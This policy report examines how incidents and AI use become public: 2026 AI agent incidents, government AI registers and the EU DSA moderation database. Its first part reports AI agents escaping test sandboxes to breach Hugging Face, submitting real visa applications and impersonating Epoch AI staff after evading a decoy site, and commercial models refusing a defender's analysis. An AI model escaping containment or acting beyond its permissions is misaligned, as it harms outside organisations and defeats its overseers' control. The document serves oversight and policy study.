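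The planned summaries may not last. California can let companies follow an equivalent federal rule instead of its own, even if that rule doesn't require them to send reports to the state. The emergency office might then have nothing to summarise. New York avoided this problem by requiring companies to send it copies of their federal reports. But a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would override the incident-reporting duties of California, New York and Illinois, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. If it passed, public knowledge of incidents would depend on what the federal government chose to publish.

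## The AI agent incidents of 2026: what the public learned and how

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies found that agents they were testing had left their test environments and broken into the systems of real organisations. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among these companies. Many of the companies' researchers told reporters that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened that summer. Reporting duties in California and the EU were already in force, so these events are a fair test of what such duties achieve.

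Three cases show who knew what, and when:

| | Breach of Hugging Face | Visa applications | Tests on Epoch AI's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose agents | OpenAI's | Anthropic's | Trajectory Labs ran the test |
| When it happened | 11–13 July | One in May, 19 in August | October |
| Who made it public | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic | Both organisations |
| When the public learned | 16 July (the breach), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 9 October | 13 November |

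### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off certain safeguards and was running the tests in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out, went looking for answers to their test tasks, and broke into Hugging Face because it seemed a likely place to find those answers.

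According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion and cut off access on 13 July. Three days later it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes an attack run from start to finish by autonomous agents. By then the company had told the police, but it did not know which model had powered the agents or who was running them.

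OpenAI also didn't know at first that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the two companies traced the breach to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's staff followed up an alert of 19 July and found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that this was five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

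OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings:

- On 8 May, an agent that could not complete a training task tried to reach the internet and failed.
- By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, and around that time an internal team saw one of them online without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
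- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took it offline and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the breach.

The public heard about these warnings late and in pieces. On 28 July, Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline, while Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how its agents had escaped. Forlini's (2026) headline, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, sums up the difference. By 30 July, OpenAI had disclosed that the agents had also used accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). OpenAI staff first traced the incident's origins back to early May at a security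 conference in Las Vegas on 5 August, as Fortune (2026) reported.

In the technical report that followed, OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, and it discloses the decision of 27 June, which reflects poorly on the company. But OpenAI withholds the name of the research model that did most of the damage, and refers to one of the affected services only as "Organization 1".

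Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim. It had to analyse more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct the attack, and it turned to AI models for help. The safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model on its own computers. A hospital or a small charity might not have been able to do this, and would then have had much less to publish.

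Hugging Face later corrected this account, clarifying that the whole campaign had lasted about four and a half days and that the agents had spent about two and a half of those inside its systems. Dubach notes that the length of an incident affects estimates of how much data was exposed. Anyone who quoted the first version would have needed a record with dated corrections to notice the change.

### Twenty visa applications

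Hoefer describes a simpler failure. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 applications there, all incomplete. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May and the other 19 to August, and reports that the department had processed none when the problem came to light. The department said publicly that the model had never compromised its systems.

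Anthropic itself reported the applications to the government. The public learned of them, and of the false tip to the Philadelphia police, on 9 October. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* as reporting that Anthropic's agents had also tried to get into a range of government websites.

An unfinished visa application presumably looks like one that a person abandoned, so the State Department had little reason to suspect a machine. If Anthropic had noticed the first one in May, it could have changed the test before the other 19. As with the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic did not publish how many transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders cannot tell whether there were only 20 applications or whether a search missed others.

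### Two reports on one day

*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), an essay by a business adviser, describes the third case. In October, Trajectory Labs, a small firm that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that did not exist. They probed the site for weaknesses and impersonated Epoch staff by name and job title. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the real one. The incident harmed no one.

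Both organisations published accounts on the same day, although no regulator required it. Trajectory disclosed its own failings, such as a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that firms testing AI should, at minimum, get informed consent from anyone whose systems a test might touch, monitor the test while it runs, and report fully afterwards.

The two reports cover one test by one firm. The public still can't tell how many other testing firms have had similar incidents and published nothing.

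### Which duties the Hugging Face breach triggered

No US law seems to have required anyone to report the breach to a government. California's officials judged it to be below their state's threshold, New York's law had not yet taken effect, and Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report agents that break out. They also doubt that the main federal hacking law applies, because it requires proof that somebody intended the unauthorised access. The chief executive of Hugging Face told reporters he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

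OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, but Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all, since nobody was hurt and the Commission's view that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches is not binding.

OpenAI sent a report that it may not have been required to send, and is now under investigation partly because the report contained too little information. So the next company's lawyers may well advise it to send nothing and dispute that it has to report. The Commission could prevent this by getting its interpretation of "serious incident" written into the law. The AI Office could also help by publishing what it found lacking in OpenAI's report.

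### Washington's response

In October the White House set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). After Anthropic's disclosures, the task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) quotes the task force as calling this "not optional". Given what Fischer and Presta found about federal law, it is unclear what would happen to a company that didn't comply. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for companies to report breaches and other incidents to the government.

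On 16 October, the federal standards institute (NIST), an intelligence agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published a separate document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

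The document defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these actions compromise the rules or safeguards its operator set up to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The rules may be implicit, and the event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

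Both definitions are based on loss of control rather than harm. The visa applications harmed nobody, so they would be near misses at most under a harm-based definition, but Hoefer thinks they look like a control incident. In OpenAI's case, the failed attempt of 8 May looks like a control near miss. The unauthorised internet access of 26 May was probably a full control incident, so a company following the guidance would have had something to report at least 46 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

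The definitions are narrow in another way. If an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, the guidance treats the action as instructed and doesn't count it as the main cause of a control incident. The definition also excludes a police officer's misuse of licence-plate cameras, and dangerous advice given to a teenager by a chatbot that is working as its operator intended. Most incidents in the AI Incident Database would never be reported through this channel.

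The word "significant" is also important because it leaves room for the kind of judgement OpenAI's on-call staff made on 27 June. The agencies list severity scores as future work.

Very little of what companies report to federal agencies will probably become public. "Share information publicly" is the last of ten voluntary practices, so a company can notify the agencies without telling the public. Hoefer describes the process Michael is designing as a way to inform federal officials. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from 2 November, lists sharing incident information as an area for future work. A journalist could request the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but companies could argue, as Tesla did, that disclosure would cause competitive harm.

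### GovAI's seven recommendations

A month before the federal guidance, the think tank GovAI recommended seven changes to the reporting laws of US states and the EU. The events of 2026 support some of them better than others:

| Recommendation | How it fits the events |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | Would have covered OpenAI's first warning in May |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | All three cases happened during testing |
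| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI arranged one voluntarily |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face learned whose agents they were a week after it had cut them off |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Stored files let the two companies match their evidence |
| Test safe harbours for early, candid reports | Weak support, because fear of the law may not have caused the delays |
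| Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI published a plan, but nobody in the US has a duty to check it |

The duty to report near misses would work only if someone recognised them. OpenAI admits that in early July its incident-response managers did not grasp the significance of the messages its agents were leaving for one another. A legal duty can't make managers understand what they see, although it might have given the team that saw an agent online in May a reason to tell somebody senior. The volume of reports is a harder problem. If the researchers who suspect thousands of escapes are right, there must be even more near misses, and an office that received reports of them all would need severity scores, which nobody has yet written.

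A reporting duty covers only the events that a company's monitoring detects. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that frontier companies monitor their models in testing almost entirely with other AI systems, because there is too much data for people to read. The federal guidance warns against relying on AI alone for monitoring.

The case for independent investigations is stronger. OpenAI deserves credit for letting METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, examine how its models had behaved. But the company chose the investigators, and GovAI observes that the limited scope of such reviews left important questions open. Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few little-known research groups and should use established security firms. OpenAI did hire one, CrowdStrike, but to assist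 its outside lawyers, an arrangement that can help keep findings confidential. The National Transportation Safety Board could investigate without an invitation when a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, but no US body has that role for AI agents.

The evidence for a safe harbour is the weakest, as an Australian case shows. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The company waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first. If the investigation was the real reason for the delay, protection from penalties would have changed little, but a deadline and the address of the right official would have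 helped.

None of GovAI's seven recommendations requires anyone to tell the public about incidents. GovAI wants lessons to reach the rest of the industry, which would make agents safer but would give citizens and legislators nothing to discuss. It notes that people learned about the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, victims and government evaluators. Even if a law adopted all seven recommendations, the public could still depend on those sources.

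### Is voluntary publication working?

Neely thinks it is. He compares the reports by Trajectory and Epoch to Lloyd's Register, which insurers funded in the nineteenth century to find out which ships were likely to sink, and to Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical devices. In both cases, private records came before laws. He concedes that two reports are a limited basis and that both organisations had reputations to protect. He thinks they stayed honest because each knew the other would publish.

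The case for this view is stronger than Neely makes it, because a candid voluntary report is more useful for public discussion than a compulsory one the public isn't allowed to read. OpenAI's technical report runs to over thirty pages and gives dates, mistakes and planned repairs. If the breach had met California's threshold, the law would have given the public at most a line in an annual summary.

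The comparison with insurers is less convincing. Lloyd's served people who lost money when a ship sank and who could refuse to insure a bad ship. Fischer and Presta observe that AI companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break into something, so nobody has a similar financial reason to demand the facts.

Fischer and Presta disagree with Neely and argue that companies still decide how, when and what to report. Their best example is Google, whose Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

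Neely's explanation accounts for much of the difference between the cases. Publication works when a second party knows what happened and is willing to speak. Hugging Face, the victim in OpenAI's case, was such a party, and OpenAI disclosed more as Hugging Face did. The State Department apparently did not know it had received visa applications from an AI agent, so Anthropic could choose what to disclose and when. Anthropic came forward, but the public depended on its goodwill to learn what had happened.

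A modest legal change could therefore require companies to tell organisations within days when an agent has entered or misused their systems. This would create the second party that Neely's argument depends on, and it would be less demanding for companies than a full public report. It wouldn't always be enough, because victims can have their own reasons for silence, as some in Anthropic's October report did.

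## Government registers of AI systems

People can be unaware that government software has handled their case, just as the State Department did not realise that 20 visa applications it received came from an AI agent. Incident data depend on somebody noticing a problem, whereas a register starts from the agency's own list of its systems.

A register lets a council discuss a system before it harms anyone, and it gives people who do report harm a named entry to link their reports to. It also makes it possible to notice systems that nobody has reported, which a database built from news stories can't do. If a city registers a benefits tool and nobody ever reports a problem with it, either the tool works well or complaints aren't getting through, and someone can check which is true.

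Most governments have no duty to publish a register of the AI systems they use. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than one in five of 135 countries require disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government but only three had a mandatory list of uses.

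### The US federal inventory

The United States has the largest national register in Das and Guha's comparison. An executive order of December 2020 told federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress later put this requirement into law in the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the questions for each edition.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until 28 January 2026 to publish their lists of AI systems in a machine-readable file. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt, as are national security systems and most basic research. Agencies must include systems still in development and systems that a contractor built or bought for them.

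On the form, agencies state what problem the AI should solve, what it produces, who supplied it, what data went into it and whether it uses personal information. A use is *high-impact* if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to important services. Once an agency deploys AI for such a use, it must also report on testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, staff training, fail-safes, appeals and public consultation. No other register in Das and Guha's comparison has a question about appeals.

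The 2025 US federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half, 1,818, are deployed or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). A Brookings researcher told FedScoop, a government technology news site, that the growth probably reflects both more use of AI and more reporting of it, as well as NASA's entries. NASA supplied 14.6% of the inventory.

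Agencies report common office tools, such as programs that summarise documents, in a separate file with one line per task. Most agencies named Microsoft Copilot there, but the file doesn't show what data staff put into the tool or who checks the results.

### Entries that change or vanish

In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (November 2026) compared the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inventories. They argue that each new inventory overwrites the last, like a palimpsest, a manuscript page that has been scraped and written over.

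They had trouble tracking individual systems from year to year, because the 2024 file has no identification numbers and 704 entries in the 2025 file lack them. They matched entries with the same name, used software to suggest further pairs with similar names and descriptions, and checked the most likely pairs by hand. This linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025, but only 150 across all three years. A use without a match may have ended, or the agency may have renamed it.

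Even the growth rate depends on the version of the file. The study counts 2,133 entries for 2024, which would make the increase 69% instead of 105%. The lower count may come from an early release, since the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* offers a 2024 file current as of 16 December 2024.

OMB's 2024 form asked whether a high-impact system could act without direct human involvement. OMB dropped that question from the 2025 form, so the latest inventory has no standard field for this information.

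Other answers disappeared because agencies reclassified systems. The study traced 272 uses that agencies had classed in 2024 as affecting rights or safety. In 2025, 44 of them were no longer classed as high-impact, so the agencies no longer had to answer the questions about assessments, monitoring and appeals. The rules required no explanation for 28 of the 44, and 18 had none. Agencies must give a reason when they decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, but the Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in that category.

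Agencies also left blank some questions they had previously answered. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs described the patient data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score and listed race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the inputs. Its 2025 entry leaves those questions blank. Across four questions that agencies had to answer in both years, Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of the answers that disappeared, and the Department of Justice accounted for 89% of those that were new. Changes in an entry therefore often reflect how an agency fills in forms more than changes in the system.

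The Department of Homeland Security uses Hurricane Score in managing individual cases. The department warned in its entry for the system that an inaccurate score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for a person.

| | 2024 entry | 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risks | False positives and bias | False positives |
| Demographic inputs | Include country of origin | Country of origin no longer listed |
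| Contesting the outcome | An established process exists | The law rules out an appeal |

The department did not explain any of these changes. It may have stopped using country of origin to calculate the score, which critics might have welcomed, or it may only have stopped mentioning that factor. In July 2026 the department listed the system as retired.

Agencies can also revise their own lists between annual editions. The Environmental Protection Agency first released its list in February. Its page, *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), offers the list as a spreadsheet dated 4 May and a plain data file dated 7 April, so the two files may differ.

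Revision can also improve the record. Agencies left fewer required answers blank in 2025 than in 2024, and Veterans Affairs later filled in most of its missing answers on risk. But a reader who has only the latest edition can't tell whether an agency corrected earlier information or deleted it.

### Germany: two platforms and no register

Germany has no national register of AI systems. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, June 2026) examines the two main platforms that come closest. The Marketplace of AI Opportunities (MaKI) covers public administration and listed 115 active systems in May 2026, plus 205 that were planned or being phased out. Plattform Lernende Systeme lists 1,305 projects and mostly promotes research and industry. Both platforms appear to rely on voluntary entries.

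The researchers turned Lorenz's 2025 proposal for a German register into checklists of criteria. The items serve five main goals: transparency about deployed systems, trust in public administration, dialogue and oversight, a central record, and compatibility with the EU's planned database of high-risk systems. The researchers marked each item as fulfilled, partly fulfilled, absent or impossible for an outsider to check. All items carry equal weight, so a missing agency logo counts as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. The individual findings are therefore more useful than the totals.

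Both platforms describe the purpose of systems reasonably well but provide little information about risk. Plattform Lernende Systeme publishes none. MaKI gives some systems a risk category without explaining it. It also has fields for data protection assessments, but these were empty for every system the researchers analysed, and the site does not explain why.

Germany's Federal Criminal Police and Federal Police have no entries in the register. Peljto and colleagues point to credible reports of AI in law enforcement, though the article they cite as an example is about the police of one state, North Rhine-Westphalia. The missing entries still matter because readers can't tell whether the federal forces have no AI or have chosen not to list it.

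Citizens can't comment on an entry or ask about it. Both platforms accept feedback only on the site as a whole, and the researchers found no citizens' forum or other public dialogue. A resident worried about a system would have to find the right official herself.

### The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Canada

| Register | Size | What it does better | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1,507 entries in mid-2026 | Asks for the legal basis and covers algorithms that follow fixed rules | A 2024 study found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing |
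| United Kingdom | 133 records in mid-2026 | Agencies fill in almost every field | Few records, although central departments have had to publish them since 2024 |
| Canada | About 400 systems in the first version | 44% of entries are still in development, so people can object before launch | Says little about staff training or human judgement |

The British records are more complete than the American ones, in which agencies fill in 55% of the available fields on average, but the US form covers far more and is therefore harder to complete. Canada presented its 2025 register as a trial version and plans to replace it by the end of 2026. Unless the replacement gives systems permanent numbers, it could repeat the American problem.

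None of these lists is complete. The European catalogue Public Sector Tech Watch has 168 Dutch entries, but Das and Guha could match only nine of them to the Dutch national register. For Britain, they matched six of 135. They may have missed some systems listed under different names, but a resident who finds no entry for a system still can't conclude that her government doesn't use it.

### One entry from a resident's side

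An unnamed Dutch city studied in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) has its own register of 20 systems, two of them out of use. One entry describes Avola, which helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. Its developers turned the text of the benefit laws into rules, which Avola applies to an applicant's records. The researchers examined the entry with four city officials, two staff members from a municipal ombudsman and two from civil society organisations.

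Suppose the city refuses a resident's application, and she finds the entry:

| What she wants to know | What the entry gives her |
|---|---|
| Did software play a part? | Yes, but a caseworker makes the final decision |
| Which records did it use? | A description of the datasets |
| Which law did it apply? | The articles |
| How often is it wrong? | Nothing |
| What did the city's risk assessments find? | Only that the city carried them out |
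| Where can she complain? | The city's own procedure, but not the ombudsman, the data protection authority or the courts |

The datasets may be her best lead, because she can check whether her own records are correct, and one ombudsman employee suggested that out-of-date personal data could cause errors. She can also compare her situation with the legal articles and ask the caseworker which condition she failed.

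She would make much less progress if she challenged the software itself. The city let the researchers read its assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights, but she could get it only through a freedom of information request. The assessment contains no error rate. The city wrote that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The register entry doesn't show how free the caseworker is to disagree with Avola or how the city handles complaints. Each complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case, and perhaps nobody looks for patterns across complaints.

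An ombudsman employee said that the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power". De Troya and colleagues conclude that registers should do more to serve people who help residents, such as ombudsmen, journalists and campaigners. This seems sensible, since a municipal ombudsman can investigate and the city has to cooperate. But these people need the assessments themselves, because a box marked "yes" is of little use to them or to residents.

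### Tying reports to entries

If each system had a permanent public number, people could connect her complaint with others. Anyone who reported a problem could quote the number, and the ombudsman could count complaints about Avola even if some people called it "the benefits computer". The register could then show how many reports each system had received and what the agency had done about them. Incidents are not among the 23 kinds of information that Das and Guha compared across registers.

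The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) allows agencies to delete the identification numbers from their public files. Das and colleagues recommend permanent numbers, with links wherever an agency renames, merges or splits an entry. They also recommend that agencies keep earlier answers visible, give a reason for every change of category, and mark separately whether an answer is blank, pending, withheld or no longer required. Without the earlier answers, a 2024 complaint about Hurricane Score would make little sense beside the 2025 entry, which lists an appeal as ruled out by law.

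Even with good links, the US inventory would not supply a denominator, because OMB's form has no field for the number of people a system affects or the number of decisions it informs. Agencies could add the number of decisions each year, at least for high-impact systems, and many must already know it.

### Paperwork, publicity and gaming

Some critics regard registers as a box-ticking exercise, and the Justice Department's repeated sentence supports that view. But Nieuwenhuizen, who studied Dutch registers, found that filling in an entry made civil servants ask whether a system was justified, what law allowed it and how they managed its risks. This helps even if no citizen reads the entry. It depends on officials having the time and knowledge to answer well, though, and the assessment of Avola suggests that they sometimes don't.

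Another complaint is that registers advertise harmless systems and leave out contentious ones. Cath and Jansen found that the early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki mostly covered uncontroversial uses and omitted areas such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing, and they warned of "ethics theater".

Suppliers have a similar incentive. The GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local governments (not the think tank GovAI), asks companies to complete a public form with 23 questions about their products. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 people who write or use them. Officials wanted to assess risks, but companies often treated the form as marketing, so their answers tended to lack the necessary detail. The paper argues that a form can still start a useful conversation between buyer and seller,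 but this does little for residents, who aren't part of that conversation. A duty to register every system in a sensitive area would help more, because leaving one out would break a rule.

Agencies may also object that disclosure helps people cheat. This is a fair concern about some details, since someone who knew the exact score that triggers a fraud check could try to stay just below it. The concern is much weaker for Avola, whose rules come from published laws, and it does not justify hiding that a system exists, how often it errs or how to appeal.

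OMB's rules let agencies withhold details that the law protects, but agencies must publish the rest of the entry and may not hide a use to avoid embarrassment or conceal mistakes. If an agency waives a safety requirement for a system and withholds that system from the register, it must still count the system in its published total of waivers.

### Who uses registers

Auditors, researchers and journalists use government AI registers. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, checked federal agencies' AI inventories in 2023 and told 15 agencies to correct theirs. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* used the inventory to compare how fast agencies were adopting AI, and FedScoop analysed which agencies disclosed high-impact uses.

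Outsiders have also reorganized the data to make it easier to search. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* lists 445 high-impact uses, only 16 of them with an appeal process. The comparison is slightly unfair, because agencies had to answer that question only for deployed systems, which numbered about 227 by Das and colleagues' figures. Even so, the inventory shows an appeal process for at most 7% of the systems where people would most need one.

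Evidence that ordinary residents use registers is much harder to find. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform, and Dutch watchdogs told Nieuwenhuizen that the entries were of limited use even to them. A resident has little reason to search a register if she doesn't know that software helped to decide her case. Printing the system's number and a link to its entry on every decision letter would give her that information when she needs it.

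## The EU database of content-moderation decisions

When an online platform in the EU removes a post, hides a product listing or suspends an account, it must tell the user why and whether software was involved. It must also send a copy of the explanation, without personal data, to a database that anyone can search or download. This database received 3.8 billion records in 180 days, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, and platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. By comparison, the AI Incident Database holds about 1,600 incidents. The EU database is therefore a good test of whether volume and free access are enough for public oversight.

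### The duty and the record

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, requires every hosting service to give the user a *statement of reasons* explaining its decision when it restricts content for being illegal or breaking its terms. Article 24(5) requires online platforms, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores, to send these statements to the European Commission as well. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) considers the statement of reasons the most developed example of a record with prescribed content for each decision.

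Suppose a breast cancer charity posts a photograph of a mastectomy scar, and a platform's software takes it down as nudity. Under the rules in the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the main fields of the record might look like this:

| Field | Required? | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Yes | Removal of content |
| Ground | Yes | Incompatible with terms and conditions |
| Category | Yes | Other violation of provider's terms and conditions |
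| Keyword | No | Nudity, or blank |
| Type of content | Yes | Image |
| Language | No | Blank |
| Facts relied on | Yes | A standard sentence about community rules |
| Who raised it | Yes | The platform itself |
| Automated detection | Yes | Yes |
| Automated decision | Yes | Fully (the other options are partially and not automated) |

### Storage and tools

The 3.8 billion records came from 367 platforms, at about 245 a second. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, an independent website that condenses the data into monthly counts, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the data. Google Shopping alone can file hundreds of millions of statements a month about product listings. The 43% figure for automation therefore probably describes the moderation of product listings better than the moderation of speech.

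Individual statements remain searchable for 180 days. The daily files stay online for 18 months and then go into an internal archive, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission's *Explore Data Overview* gives the period online as five years. If the FAQ is right, the public can no longer download files from before the June 2024 European election.

The overview also rates the skill that each tool requires:

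| Tool | Skill | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Low | Shows totals, with no filter for country or language |
| File download | Medium | Up to 5 GB for each day of data |
| Research API | High | Covers six months and requires an access token |
| Python package | High | Needs a few GB of storage for each day of data |

A Portuguese legislator who wants to know how often platforms remove posts in Portuguese can't find out from the dashboard. She could hire someone to process the files, but language is an optional field, so the files might not contain the answer either.

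### Categories that overlap

In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) examined whether the database's categories fit the rules that platforms enforce. They used GPT-4.1 to match passages from 447 policy documents, covering 31 very large services, to 14 specific categories and three catch-alls. One catch-all, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", received 21.4% of the matches, more than any specific category. It often appeared alongside a specific category.

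The matching was poor, and one of the researchers, who labelled 75 passages by hand, agreed with only about 30% of the model's choices. The list of categories itself is better evidence. The catch-all has keywords for nudity and age restrictions, although there is a separate category for protecting minors. Since any forbidden post also violates the platform's terms, a platform can always pick the catch-all without being wrong. The catch-all is currently the most common category in the database.

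An earlier study by Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) estimated that more than 99.8% of statements cited the company's own terms instead of a law. The database therefore mostly records companies enforcing their own rules. Readers can learn little from it about how much illegal content companies remove, because a company can remove an illegal post under its terms without mentioning the law. Ground and category are also separate fields, so a statement that cites the terms can still name fraud as its category. Ranucci and colleagues overlook this distinction when they treat the 99.8% figure as a measure of how often platforms use the catch-all category.

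### Two accounts of the same decisions

Platforms also publish transparency reports with totals for each half-year. Since July 2025 these have had to follow a common template, so researchers can compare them with the database by computer. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, did this for eight large social media platforms. They collected all 630 million statements that the platforms filed in the second half of 2025. The table shows restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, which should match:

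| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

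Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which column is closer to the true count, and both may miss restrictions that a platform never disclosed. Different counting rules could explain a gap like Pinterest's. But YouTube reported nearly 180 times as many restrictions as it submitted to the database, so its two figures probably measure different things.

X filed about 218,000 statements, all about illegal content, and labelled almost every item as *synthetic media*, the database's term for artificially generated material. It reported handling practically all of these items without automation on the day they appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. TikTok never used the synthetic media label. Neither the more than 200,000 cases recorded for X nor the absence of cases for TikTok is a reliable measure of action against deepfakes, so a legislator could not use these figures to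 compare the two platforms.

Publicity has not fixed this. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), which two of the same researchers worked on, audited the 353 million records that the eight platforms filed in the first 100 days. At that time, X was already filing statements only about illegal content.

The fields on automation, which matter most for oversight of AI, are no more consistent. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partly automated, but its report describes most of them as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define these terms more precisely. Until it does, the 43% figure on the database's home page depends on how each company interprets "fully".

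### Why readers can't tell whether a decision was right

The database leaves out the content itself. This is reasonable, since publishing a removed post could repeat the harm it did, for example if it was an intimate photograph shared without consent. But a reader could not tell from the record of the mastectomy photograph whether the platform had removed a health campaign or pornography. The record also leaves out the charity's side, and no field shows whether the charity appealed or the platform restored the picture.

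If a platform wrongly leaves a threat online, the database has no record of it, because platforms file a statement only when they restrict something. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested how platforms respond when users report illegal content. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament, cites the results. Platforms removed only 57% of the illegal content HateAid reported, even after it had used every available remedy. The share of successful internal complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. HateAid is a campaigning organisation, and the public database can't be used to check its figures.

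Error rates appear only in the transparency reports, where each company assesses its own software. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for users' content but a recall of 0.15%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software catches, so taken literally, YouTube's software caught 15 of every 10,000. Both figures can be true if very few videos break the rules, because software that flags almost nothing will still be right about nearly every video. The recall figure could also be a mistake or use an unusual definition, because YouTube reported 99.96% for advertisements. Nobody can check the figures without seeing the videos.

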